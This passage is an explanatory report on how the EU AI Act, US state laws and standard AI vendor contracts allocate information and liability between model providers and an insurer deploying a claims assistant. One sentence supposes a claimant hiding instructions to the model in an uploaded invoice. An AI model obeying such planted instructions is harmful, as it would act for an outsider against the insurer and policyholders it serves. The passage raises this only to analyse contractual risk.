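The form also has no field for test results, error rates or known weaknesses. Punzi and colleagues say it encourages providers to record known limitations, but the closest field covers kinds of system, where a provider may choose to list those the model should not be built into. A provider could complete the form and still fall short of Article 53, which requires documentation that gives an understanding of the model's limitations.

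Another commitment in the Transparency chapter may be more useful than the form. Signatories agree to give system providers further information that they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to comply with the Act, normally within 14 days of a request. An insurer that builds its own assistant could ask how the model provider tested the reading of scanned forms in Portuguese. It would have grounds to expect an answer within 14 days, unlike a customer who asks a sales team.

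### Trade secrets, open models and written agreements

Article 53 requires model providers to give system providers information, but this duty does not override protections for trade secrets and confidential business information. In practice, the model provider first decides what counts as secret, and a system provider that has never seen the information cannot easily challenge that decision. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, proposes that a trusted third party check sensitive information and vouch for it without passing it on. He suggests that providers could share the information with regulators instead, but concedes that the Act gives neither route a legal basis of its own.

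Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, and publish its weights, architecture and usage information, don't have to supply the documentation. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most powerful models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is in this category. It therefore gives an insurer that downloads a smaller open model little information beyond the model's card on Hugging Face.

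For high-risk systems, Article 25(4) also requires the system provider and its suppliers to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that the system provider needs to comply. The July 2026 amendments added "AI model" to the list of things supplied, which makes clear that model providers count as suppliers. Open-source suppliers are generally exempt, but those that supply general-purpose models are not. It is hard to see how a written agreement would work for a model that anyone can download without contacting the developer.

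The same difficulty arises whenever a firm gets a model through a cloud platform. If a firm builds hiring software on Alibaba's Qwen through Bedrock, for example, the seller is AWS. The Article describes an agreement between the system provider and each supplier, but this firm may have had no dealings with Alibaba beyond accepting its licence. Schnurr recommends that information follow the existing contracts, so the firm would ask AWS and AWS would ask Alibaba. He points out that the Act barely addresses that last step.

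Schnurr also wants the duty to apply only where the supplier has a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. Suppliers could rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless they knew of such a use and had accepted it. He argues that uncertain or excessive duties would lead suppliers to withhold their products from fields such as medicine, where AI could do a lot of good. That worry seems reasonable, but large suppliers would benefit from the narrower reading, and CERRE, the think tank that published the paper, acknowledges support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Deployers might prefer the paper's list of what suppliers could share, which includes how performance varies between contexts, what might make it deteriorate, and serious incidents in other customers' systems that use the same model. The insurer would like all of these, but they are proposals,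 and its claims assistant is probably not high-risk.

The Act lets the AI Office publish model terms for these agreements, but Punzi and colleagues reported in November 2026 that it had not yet done so. The Commission has also planned guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain, according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

### Signatories, enforcement and dates

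The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page names 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the Code restricts innovation, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list either. The Act still binds these companies, but they must demonstrate compliance in some other way, and a system provider cannot hold them to the Code's 14-day deadline.

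The duties on model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, require changes, or have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm WSGR in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogues with providers as the AI Office's preferred tool and the new powers as a fallback.

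The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Nothing in either report suggests that the AI Office has started checking what providers tell the companies that build on their models.

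Those companies can at least complain. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a dedicated channel through which they can report a model provider. A complaint might get the insurer its documents. It would not get the insurer any money, since fines go to the public purse. (Compensation under EU product liability law is a separate matter.)

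The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments in force since 27 July, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for the uses in Annex III as 2 December 2027, and the delay also covers the instructions for use and the written agreements under Article 25. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reported August 2028 as the date for AI in regulated products. Under the Act's transitional provisions, systems already on the market when the rules start to apply generally come under them only if their design later changes significantly. A company that buys hiring software in the summer of 2027 may therefore wait a long time for the instructions for use.

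### The hiring system

The hiring checklist that Punzi and colleagues wrote with staff of Intesa Sanpaolo shows what a system provider still lacks after receiving the documents. In their scenario, a bank uses another company's model, without further training, to build software that reads CVs, scores applicants and produces a shortlist. Hiring is on the Annex III list, so the bank must demonstrate compliance with Articles 9 to 15. The checklist divides these articles and the annex on technical documentation into 94 requirements and 488 questions.

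The bank can answer some of these questions alone, such as which languages it supports for CVs. Others depend on the model provider, such as whether the bank can see the whole computation of a candidate's score, including the parts that a third party's component performs. For a closed model, the bank can offer the provider's model card and the bank's own justification for the measures it used to test the scores. Only authorities receive the provider's detailed account of how it trained the model and why it made its choices. The bank remains legally responsible for showing that the system complies.

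The gap also affects the personnel department, which relies on the bank's developers for its instructions. A rejected applicant can ask the department to explain the main elements of the decision. If the developers don't know why the model gave the applicant a low score, the department can't tell them.

Punzi and colleagues conclude that neither the Act nor the Code closes this gap. They see the most promise in written agreements that state whether, and on what conditions, a model is suitable for high-risk use. They base this on a close reading of the legal texts. They did not test whether a provider would refuse a bank's request, and they have not yet tested the checklist with users.

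The missing training documents would also probably help less than the paper implies. A 400-word account of training methods would not explain why one applicant scored lower than another, but the bank's own tests with altered CVs would come closer. The withheld fields on languages, places and bias would be more useful than that account, because the bank could use them to decide which groups of applicants to test first.

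### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Covered developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, and they can use a system card for this if it contains the required information.

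The report is public, so the insurer can read it whether it builds its own system or buys one. It must include a way to contact the developer, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The statute doesn't require developers to report accuracy on ordinary tasks, bias, what happens to customers' data or when they will retire the model. Developers may redact trade secrets, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

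SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, and large developers from making such statements about compliance with their own safety frameworks. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, compared with a European maximum of at least €15 million, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. The prohibition doesn't cover other claims, so if a developer exaggerated how well its model reads invoices, the insurer would have to rely on its contract or on general law against deceptive selling.

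New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, as amended, closely follows California's law. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, including a false statement, and up to $3 million for later ones. New York is setting up the oversight office inside its Department of Financial Services, which also regulates insurers. The office's staff may eventually understand both the insurance and the AI sides of the claims assistant, but the reports they receive will be about catastrophes.

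### How far the duties close the gap

When the EU was negotiating the Act, one camp wanted duties only for companies that sell finished systems. It argued that these companies would buy models only from developers that supplied enough information and guarantees, which would press developers to provide them. *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023), by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, examined the terms of five developers and found that none gave customers an enforceable assurance of quality, reliability or accuracy. The finding is three years old, but it is a good argument for a legal duty, since small customers had evidently not obtained such promises by bargaining.

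The documentation form that most of the large providers have signed up to has no place for test results for different groups or for known ways the model fails. Teichmann likens the required documentation to a model card that includes both. He thinks standard documentation ensures that integrators get what they need to manage their own risks, and that they can ask for more where gaps remain. He would largely be right if providers wrote such a card. Written agreements could supply the missing information, but they are a year away and only for high-risk systems.

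The critics are most persuasive about anything that depends on the particular use, such as how often the assistant will misread a dentist's bill, because the law cannot make a provider disclose what it does not know. Schnurr accepts that a system provider can, in principle, test the finished system on its own and use the supplier's information to help find the causes of poor results.

The provider already has much of the missing information, though, such as the languages in the training data, the conditions under which the model did badly in tests and the faults that other customers have reported. The documents leave it out because the drafters chose to keep them general. The Commission could change part of this without a new law, because Article 53 lets it amend Annex XII as the technology develops. Known failure modes would be an obvious first addition, since the amended Article 25 already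 requires some sellers to disclose them.

Until then, an insurer that builds its own assistant should ask for the completed form and send its follow-up questions in writing, citing Article 53. An insurer that buys an assistant has to get the same material through the integrator. It could refuse to sign until it has seen the provider's documentation and the integrator has passed on its questions.

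## Warranties and liability caps in standard contracts

Fines on a provider do not compensate the insurer, so it needs a claim under its contract to recover its own losses. Two lawyers at the firm Goodwin, writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describe three tiers of contract with model developers: off-the-shelf terms, enterprise options for larger customers, and negotiated deals for only the largest. An insurer that spends $300,000 a year will probably be on standard terms, and four clauses in those terms largely determine what it could recover.

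### How the four clauses fit together

A warranty is a contractual promise that something is true, for example that a service will do what its manual describes. If the promise is false, the customer can generally make a claim without showing that the provider was careless. In many countries the law adds some unstated promises to a sale, called implied warranties, such as that a product suits the purpose the buyer described to the seller. Sellers use disclaimers to remove these, usually by supplying the product "as is", so that only the written promises remain.

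The other two clauses limit the amount a customer can recover. An exclusion of indirect loss removes whole types of damage from the claim. Direct loss is what ordinarily follows from the breach; the clearest example is a customer receiving a service worth less than promised. Indirect loss, also called consequential loss, arises from what the particular customer was doing with the service. Lawyers often dispute the boundary between the two. A liability cap limits the remaining damages, often to the fees paid over some period.

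The insurer therefore has to find a promise that the disclaimer doesn't exclude, prove that the provider broke it, and show that the loss was direct. The liability cap matters only if the insurer can do all three, so a high cap is of little use if the provider has promised nothing about the model.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

In its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic warrants that it has authority to enter into the contract and that doing so does not violate its own corporate rules. It warrants nothing about the model, provides the service and outputs "as is", and specifically disclaims any warranty that they are accurate, complete or error-free. The customer gives the same two warranties and also warrants that it has all the rights and permissions needed to submit its inputs. For the insurer, that covers every repair photograph and doctor's letter it submits from its claim files.

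Anthropic makes some promises that are not labelled warranties in its terms. It must not train models on customers' content, and it must protect confidential information and comply with the laws that apply to its provision of the service. If Anthropic failed to supply the documentation that Article 53 of the AI Act requires, an insurer in the EU could argue that it had also breached its contractual promise to comply with the law. The insurer would still have to show that the missing documentation caused it a direct loss, which would be hard.

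OpenAI goes further, warranting in the May 2025 text of its Services Agreement that its services will "conform in all material respects with the Documentation" for as long as the contract runs. It provides everything else "as is". The agreement now in force took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. It very probably still contains the warranty, because the version that the US General Services Administration approved on 30 April 2026 has the same promise and the same definition of Documentation. The promise also appears in OpenAI's *Business Terms*, apparently from November 2023.

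| | Anthropic | OpenAI, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Promise about how the service works | None | Conforms materially to the Documentation |
| Promise that outputs are accurate | None | None |
| Indirect loss | Not recoverable | Recoverable only for gross negligence, wilful misconduct, or breach of security, confidentiality or (by the customer) usage restrictions |
| Cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Amount paid in the 12 months before the event |
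| Outside the cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct, fees owed |
| Disputes | One arbitrator, in San Francisco or Dublin | One arbitrator, in San Francisco, elsewhere by agreement, or remotely |

The caps apply to both sides, so they also protect the customer. The exceptions matter most if data leaks. If OpenAI broke its security commitments and exposed the insurer's medical files, the insurer could claim indirect losses as well as direct ones. But unless OpenAI had been grossly negligent or worse, the cap would still limit the insurer's recovery to a year's fees. Anthropic's exclusion of indirect losses has no exception for confidentiality.

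OpenAI's warranty also excludes beta services, which include anything OpenAI labels as a preview, early access or evaluation release. OpenAI accepts no liability for these services and warns that they may change without notice and have not had the same security auditing as its other services. If the insurer builds on a preview model, it is in much the same position as an Anthropic customer, except that it cannot make even a capped claim.

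### Whether a system card counts as Documentation

OpenAI defines Documentation as "the documentation OpenAI provides to Customer or otherwise makes publicly available". If that definition included system cards, OpenAI would be liable, up to the cap, for a service that did not match its card, which would help the insurer more than any other standard term.

The words are broad enough. A system card is a document about the model, and OpenAI publishes it. An arbitrator might also apply the old rule that an ambiguous term counts against whoever wrote it. (Anthropic's terms rule this out by providing that neither party is the drafter. OpenAI's May 2025 text has no such provision.)

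OpenAI would have a good reply, though, because "documentation" in the software business normally means the technical pages that explain how to use a product. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, use the word this way when they require customers to follow the "applicable documentation" on the company's developer site. A service can conform to a technical specification, but it is less clear what conforming to a report of pre-launch tests would mean. The narrower reading seems more likely to win. Both companies send disputes to arbitration, which usually leaves no published judgment, so few people will learn which reading prevails.

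The insurer might not gain much even if it won the argument. Suppose a card reported that the model invents a fact in 2% of difficult cases, and the insurer measured 6% on its own insurance claims. OpenAI would point out that its test used different material. To prove a mismatch, the insurer would have to rerun the same test, and providers seldom publish enough to allow that. Flat statements about the service would be more useful. If a card stated that a filter checks all API traffic, and the filter was switched off for some customers, the service would plainly differ from its description.

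OpenAI also writes the Documentation and can change it, and the warranty isn't tied to the text as it stood on the day of purchase. A careful insurer would save dated copies of the technical pages it relies on. It could also ask for a sentence in its order form stating that the system card counts as Documentation, because the order form takes precedence over the rest of the agreement.

Anthropic's system cards are not part of its contract with customers. The parties' entire agreement consists of the terms and the documents they incorporate, such as the usage policy and the price list. A customer that had relied on Anthropic's original statement about the training data for Claude Opus 4.5 would therefore have had no warranty to invoke when Anthropic corrected it.

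### Google and Microsoft

ConductAtlas' *Google disclaims all implied warranties for Services* describes a position close to Anthropic's, and ConductAtlas reports that Google Cloud also caps its liability at 12 months' fees. In a version of its terms for the US government, however, Google warrants for 60 days from receipt that its services will perform substantially as the accompanying written materials describe. That would cover a trial period but not a model that got worse months after purchase.

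If an insurer buys Google Cloud services through a reseller, Google calculates its liability cap from what the insurer paid the reseller, and can require the insurer to disclose the figure. Any credits for downtime come only from the reseller. The insurer might have two contracts, each with its own cap, but Google does not pay damages to the extent that the insurer has already claimed them from the reseller for the same event.

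Microsoft's most prominent promises about OpenAI's models on Azure concern data. The Goodwin lawyers quote its commitments that customers' prompts and outputs are not available to OpenAI or to other customers, and that nobody uses them to improve the models. These commitments help answer the insurer's fourth question, where data go, but not its first, how well the model reads a claim. For the quality of the service, an Azure customer has to look at Microsoft's general customer agreement, or at Anthropic's terms if it uses Claude there.

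### What the deployer takes on

The standard terms also make the deployer responsible for evaluating outputs. Anthropic makes the customer responsible for deciding whether outputs suit its use, including where a person should review them. OpenAI makes the customer "solely responsible" for all use of outputs and for evaluating their accuracy.

This duty to check answers can easily cost more than the model. If a claims handler needed two minutes per answer, checking a million answers a year would take about 33,000 hours and, at $40 an hour, cost $1.3 million, more than four times the insurer's fee. The extra cost could be lower, because handlers would spend some of that time on the claims anyway and the insurer could check low-value claims more lightly. Even so, an insurer that budgets only for the API leaves out most of the cost of using a service supplied "as is".

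Anthropic's customers must also warn their users that factual statements in outputs may be false and that users should check them independently. The insurer's claims handlers are users, and they can check a draft against the file. If the insurer later offered policyholders a chatbot, it would have to give them the same warning, but a policyholder who asks whether her roof is covered can do little to check the answer except ask the insurer.

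Customers are also responsible for other people's conduct. Anthropic holds customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, and OpenAI explicitly includes the actions of people who reach the model through the customer's own application. OpenAI also makes the customer responsible for all input. If a claimant hid instructions to the model in an uploaded invoice, the contract would treat them as the insurer's own input, even though the model's resistance to such attacks depends heavily on how OpenAI trained it.

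The deployer's burden grows as the software does more by itself. For agentic features, which act on a user's behalf, OpenAI's November 2026 service terms make the user responsible for the actions taken and for suitable oversight, including setting limits and reviewing what the agent does. The insurer's assistant only drafts letters, but if the insurer used an agentic feature to send letters or approve payments, it would be responsible for any mistaken action under these terms.

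### A $4 million error

Suppose handlers work from the assistant's summaries of long claim files, and for several weeks the summaries leave out payments the insurer has already made. The handlers overpay 1,280 claims by an average of $2,500, which comes to $3.2 million. Reopening the files costs another $500,000, and the insurer loses $300,000 from customers who leave after it asks for the money back. The total is $4 million.

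If the model simply overlooked the earlier payments, the insurer recovers nothing from either company, since neither promises accurate outputs. The insurer would have a case against OpenAI if the cause were a fault that contradicted the Documentation, for example if the technical pages stated that the API reads every page of a file up to a certain length but it was dropping the last ten. To make that claim, the insurer would have to find out why the output omitted the payments.

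The parties would then argue over which losses are direct. The insurer would say that overpaid claims are the natural result of a document reader that skips pages. OpenAI would answer that the overpayments came from the insurer's use of the summaries, which the insurer had agreed to check. OpenAI probably has the stronger argument, though an arbitrator could go either way. The lost customers are the weakest part of the claim, because the exclusion expressly covers lost profits. On the strictest view, the direct loss is only the fees for the faulty period, which would be $25,000 for one month.

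| Outcome | Recovery | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| No term breached | $0 | 0% |
| Breach, but only one month's fees count as direct loss | $25,000 | 0.6% |
| Breach two months into the contract, with direct loss above the cap | $50,000 | 1.25% |
| Breach after a full year, with direct loss above the cap | $300,000 | 7.5% |

So the cap leaves the insurer with at least $3.7 million of the loss, before legal costs. As the third row shows, caps based on past fees are lowest in the first months, when the insurer has had the least time to find faults. They also fall with the price, so an insurer that moved to a model at half the price would eventually have half the cover, although its policyholders' claims would be as large as before. OpenAI's cap applies to its total liability under the agreement, so a second incident in the same year may not entitle the insurer to another $300,000.

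The law can override some of these terms. Many legal systems refuse to enforce limits on liability for fraud or deliberate harm, but an ordinary software fault is neither. ConductAtlas notes that mandatory law in the EU may override Google's cap for certain kinds of harm. The Future of Life Institute noted in a 2023 study that laws against liability limits are less likely to help in deals between businesses than in sales to consumers.

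### How common documentation warranties are

The best-known figures come from TermScout, a company that rates and certifies technology contracts. It gave Olga Mack, an affiliate of Stanford's legal technology centre CodeX, limited, anonymised access to its data. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, published by Stanford in 2025, compares a sample of AI vendors' contracts with those for other online software (software as a service, or SaaS).

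| What the contract contains | AI vendors | SaaS |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty that the product complies with its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Commitment to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Indemnity for third parties' intellectual property claims | 33% | Not given |
| Cap on the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Cap on the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |

The 17% figure appears twice, for two different promises that are easy to confuse. The 33% figure does not concern warranties. The 88% figure is the share of AI vendors that cap their liability and does not measure how low the caps are. Mack writes that the caps often fall below industry norms, but gives no amounts.

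The comparison on documentation warranties probably points in the right direction, but Mack does not report how many contracts were in the sample or which vendors wrote them. Most AI vendors are integrators and small software firms, and the largest providers may differ from them a good deal. For instance, 92% of the AI contracts claimed rights to use customers' data beyond what the service needed, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI both promise not to train on business customers' content by default. On documentation warranties, OpenAI belongs with the 17% and Anthropic with the rest.

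Disclaimers, by contrast, are common. ConductAtlas' *No warranty that Services will meet Customer requirements* (2026) found clauses of this type on 292 of the 352 platforms it tracks, including Netflix. The insurer's word processor almost certainly came with a similar clause. But the insurer can see for itself whether a word processor has saved a letter correctly, which is harder to do with an AI model's summary of a medical report.

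Business terms have improved since the Future of Life Institute's study, when most of the five developers it examined limited their liability to $200 or less, or to the price paid. The insurer can now at least cite a liability cap equal to a full year of fees.

### The providers' case

If a provider promised accuracy to every customer, those with low-risk uses would help pay for the risks of the others, because the provider sells them all the same model at the same price. A wrong digit might cost $4 million for an insurer that uses the model to pay claims, but would only be a nuisance to someone writing a wedding speech. The provider also has no control over how customers write their prompts or check the answers.

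The potential losses are large compared with the price. If the provider fully covered the insurer's 1,000 serious errors a year (one answer in a thousand), an average loss of $300 per error would use up the entire $300,000 fee before any computing costs. The provider would also struggle to spread the risk as an insurance company does, because a fault in one model can affect thousands of customers in the same week. Full cover would also give customers less reason to check the answers, and they can usually catch mistakes at the lowest cost.

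According to Mack, vendors also argue that AI is probabilistic and so doesn't fit rigid warranties. This argument is weaker than the one about price, because it rules out only a promise that every answer will be right. Vendors could still make promises about error rates, just as cloud companies promise a level of uptime without knowing when the next outage will come. Mack suggests tying warranties to specific performance measures, with service credits or retraining of the model as the remedy, or backing them with insurance. A credit of 10% of one month's fee would be worth only $2,500 to the insurer, so it would benefit more from having an agreed measurement than from the money.

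None of these arguments is a reason for a provider not to warrant statements about its own conduct. The provider controls whether it ran a test as described, whether the model it serves is the one it tested, and whether it knew of a serious fault at the time of sale. These facts don't depend on how the customer uses the model, and a warranty limited to them would cost an honest provider very little. Anthropic's standard terms contain no such warranty, and OpenAI's would cover at most the statements that an arbitrator accepted as Documentation.

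The Goodwin lawyers say that higher-priced enterprise plans can include a higher cap and limits on the customer's own liability. Before paying extra, the insurer should check whether the plan also adds a promise about the model. Without one, the insurer would recover nothing when the assistant misreads a file, even with a $3 million cap.

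## Indemnities, insurance and who pays for harm

Warranties and caps govern what the insurer can recover for its own losses. A policyholder or publisher who claims to have been harmed will usually sue the insurer, because the insurer sent the letter. An indemnity is a provider's promise to pay for certain claims of this kind. The liability cap does not apply to it, so it is the most valuable promise in a standard contract for the claims it covers.

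### From lawsuit to payment

Suppose the claims assistant drafts a standard letter about roof repairs that copies four paragraphs from a surveyors' handbook. The insurer sends the letter to 3,000 policyholders, and the handbook's publisher sues for copyright infringement.

The insurer must tell the provider of a claim promptly. Under Anthropic's terms, late notice releases Anthropic only if the delay materially harms the defence. The provider then takes over the case, choosing the lawyers and the strategy, and the insurer must cooperate. The provider may want to fight for a ruling that helps its whole business when the insurer just wants the case to end.

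An Anthropic customer can reject a settlement that makes it admit wrongdoing or take on a continuing obligation. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement requires the customer's consent to a settlement unless it leaves the customer with no liability, no admission and no loss of rights. The customer may also take part in its own defence at its own expense.

If the publisher wins, Anthropic pays the judgment. OpenAI promises to cover damages and costs payable to the third party, including reasonable legal fees. Neither promises to pay for the insurer's staff time or for reprinting 3,000 letters. OpenAI can respond to a likely infringement claim about its service by buying a licence or replacing the service. If neither is commercially practicable, it can end the contract and refund unused prepayments, which would leave the insurer without its assistant even if it were fully indemnified.

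### What the indemnities exclude

The standard indemnities cover intellectual property claims. Anthropic's covers claims about both its training data and outputs, and Google Cloud offers a separate indemnity for each. None covers a policyholder who received wrong advice, an applicant who alleges discrimination, a patient who was injured, or a supplier whom an AI agent paid by mistake. If an agent makes a wrong payment, OpenAI tells users to contact their bank or payment provider.

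Even intellectual property claims can fall outside the cover. The table compares five common exclusions. (OpenAI's are from November 2026 and Microsoft's from August 2026.)

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer changed the output | Excluded to the extent that the change caused the claim | Excluded | Excluded if the customer should have known the result was likely to infringe | Excluded |
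| Customer combined it with other products | Excluded to the extent that the combination caused the claim | Excluded | An older standard clause excludes combined products | Excluded if the combination caused the claim and Google did not authorise it |
| Customer switched off safeguards | No separate exclusion | Excluded, also if the customer ignored or did not use them | Excluded | Excluded |
| Beta or preview features | No separate exclusion in the main terms | Excluded | Previews are not meant for production use | Excluded |
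| Trademark claims over output used in trade | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

The insurer's handlers edit most drafts before sending them. If a handler corrected a date and the copied paragraphs came from the model, Anthropic's cover should still apply, because the correction did not cause the claim. OpenAI's output indemnity, however, "does not apply" where the customer modified the output or used it with another company's products. Read literally, that would exclude almost every API customer, since API output always goes into somebody else's software. An arbitrator would probably look for a narrower reading, but the insurer should still keep the unedited drafts, because they show whether the model or a handler wrote the offending text.

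Google adds an exclusion for customers who keep using an output after the rights holder notifies them of a claim, according to Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*. It covers only services the customer pays for, not use through credits or a free tier. Anthropic also covers only paid use, and it excludes claims that a customer infringed a patent by putting into practice an invention described in an output.

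#### Microsoft's homework

Microsoft asks the most of its customers. Its Customer Copyright Commitment extends its usual duty to defend customers so that it covers the output of certain AI products. Customers who can configure the product's instructions or safety systems, as with OpenAI's models on Azure, must also follow Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*. The insurer would have to instruct the model not to infringe copyright, test its assistant for copied material, fix any significant copying and keep the test report. For writing assistance and other open text generation, it must also run two filters in blocking mode, one for protected text and one for attempts to get around the safeguards. If it uses the faster option, which filters text after delivery, the commitment does not cover anything the filters flag later.

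The insurer has to prove all this when it makes a claim, possibly years after it built the assistant. Leaving the default settings alone is not enough, as SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026) points out in its account of the August revision. Even before that revision, Berry (2025), an analyst at Directions on Microsoft, thought few customers would meet the conditions. The list of covered products can also shrink. SAMexpert reports that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, lost its copyright designation without an announcement, and the June entries in Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* do not mention the change.

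OpenAI's customers have better protection against such changes. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI cannot materially reduce the output indemnity that applied when the contract began unless the customer agrees in writing. Anthropic can change its terms on 30 days' notice, though not retroactively.

#### Which company gives the indemnity

Which company indemnifies the insurer, if any, depends on how the insurer accesses the model. In April 2026, Google Cloud's list of indemnified services included only Google's own model families for its main model API. An insurer that uses Claude on Azure would look to Anthropic for an indemnity too. The licence for OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models contains no indemnity.

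An insurer that buys finished claims software has the weakest position. Anthropic's customer is the integrator that sold the software, so Anthropic's indemnity protects the integrator and its personnel, successors and assigns. The insurer needs a separate indemnity from the integrator, and only a third of the AI vendors in the TermScout sample gave one.

### What the deployer promises in return

Customers also indemnify providers, often for a wider range of claims. Anthropic's customers must defend it against third-party claims related to their inputs, or to use that breaks its usage policy or other restrictions. If a claimant's doctor sued Anthropic because the insurer had uploaded a medical report without permission, the insurer would have to pay for the defence and any judgment.

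OpenAI goes further in the May 2025 agreement, where the customer indemnifies it against claims related to the customer's own applications, which would include the claims assistant. If a policyholder sued both companies because the model had misread her file, OpenAI could ask the insurer to pay for both defences. The cap does not apply to this obligation, so the insurer's liability to OpenAI would be unlimited, while OpenAI would owe the insurer at most one year's fees for the same kind of error.

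The two indemnities can also conflict. A copyright claim over text in the roof letter concerns both OpenAI's output and the insurer's application. Microsoft's terms expressly remove the customer's duty to defend Microsoft where its copyright commitment applies. OpenAI's May 2025 text has no such rule, although the specific promise about outputs ought to prevail over the general one about applications.

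Microsoft has a harsher clause for what it calls high-risk use, where a failure of the service could cause death, serious injury, or physical or environmental damage. The customer must indemnify Microsoft for any resulting claims, including claims that Microsoft was negligent, and no liability limit applies. This clause is unlikely to cover a claims department, but it could easily cover a hospital that uses a model to sort emergency patients. The hospital would have to design its system so that people stay reasonably safe when the model fails.

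### What an indemnity signals

Buyers can infer something about quality from a guarantee when it would cost the seller of a bad product more than the seller of a good one. A carmaker that knew its engines were weak would lose money on a ten-year engine warranty. By that test, the copyright indemnities are mildly informative, since providers evidently expect few successful claims against customers or believe they can afford them. They know how large copyright claims can be, because Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, though that case concerned Anthropic's own conduct and no customers were defendants.

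The indemnities are very weak evidence of a model's safety. Anthropic's clause is the same for every model it sells under its commercial terms, regardless of the results in the model's system card. If a new version made up policy numbers twice as often, Anthropic's exposure under the indemnity would not change.

Copyright is an obvious risk for a provider to take on, because the provider alone chose the training data and claims against different customers raise much the same legal questions, so it can prepare one defence and reuse it. Accuracy depends partly on the customer, so the missing cover for wrong answers is not necessarily an admission that the models are bad. A buyer would learn more from a promise that varied with quality, such as a higher cap for a model with a lower measured error rate.

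### Wrong advice: Moffatt v. Air Canada

When a claim falls outside the indemnity, the deployer generally pays. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt for wrong advice from the airline's chatbot. Moffatt was booking flights after a grandmother's death, and the chatbot said that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The chatbot linked to a page stating that the airline did not give the discount after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

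Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The tribunal applied ordinary negligence law, though the sum is small and the decision does not bind other courts. The link to the correct page did not protect the airline from liability, because the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of its website against another. This should worry an insurer that plans to give policyholders a chatbot and rely on a notice telling them to verify its answers. None of the standard terms above would indemnify a deployer in Air Canada's position,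 because the claim did not involve intellectual property.

### Discrimination: Mobley v. Workday

Claimants may sometimes be able to sue the software vendor directly rather than the deployer. Workday sells human resources software to employers, so it is in the integrator's position in the chain. Derek Mobley and other job applicants sued it in federal court in California in 2023, alleging that its AI screening tools discriminate by race, sex, age and disability.

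The court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could be the employers' agent, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). The court found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates to the company. In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin let the age claim go forward as a collective action, which other applicants can choose to join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the standard for this step a low bar.

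Lin expanded Workday's potential liability on 22 June 2026 by allowing people outside California to bring claims under the state's law, because Workday allegedly took part in the conduct from its headquarters there (Reuters, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, Claims Journal, 2026). She also let a claim proceed that the software uses gaps in employment as a proxy for disability. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, she rejected Workday's argument that it could not be liable if the employer was not.

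More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse the wider classes the plaintiffs want, which it says would include millions of applicants (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Workday argues that no evidence shows its AI scored most of those who joined. It also argues that applicants reported the same rejections or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has found that the software discriminated.

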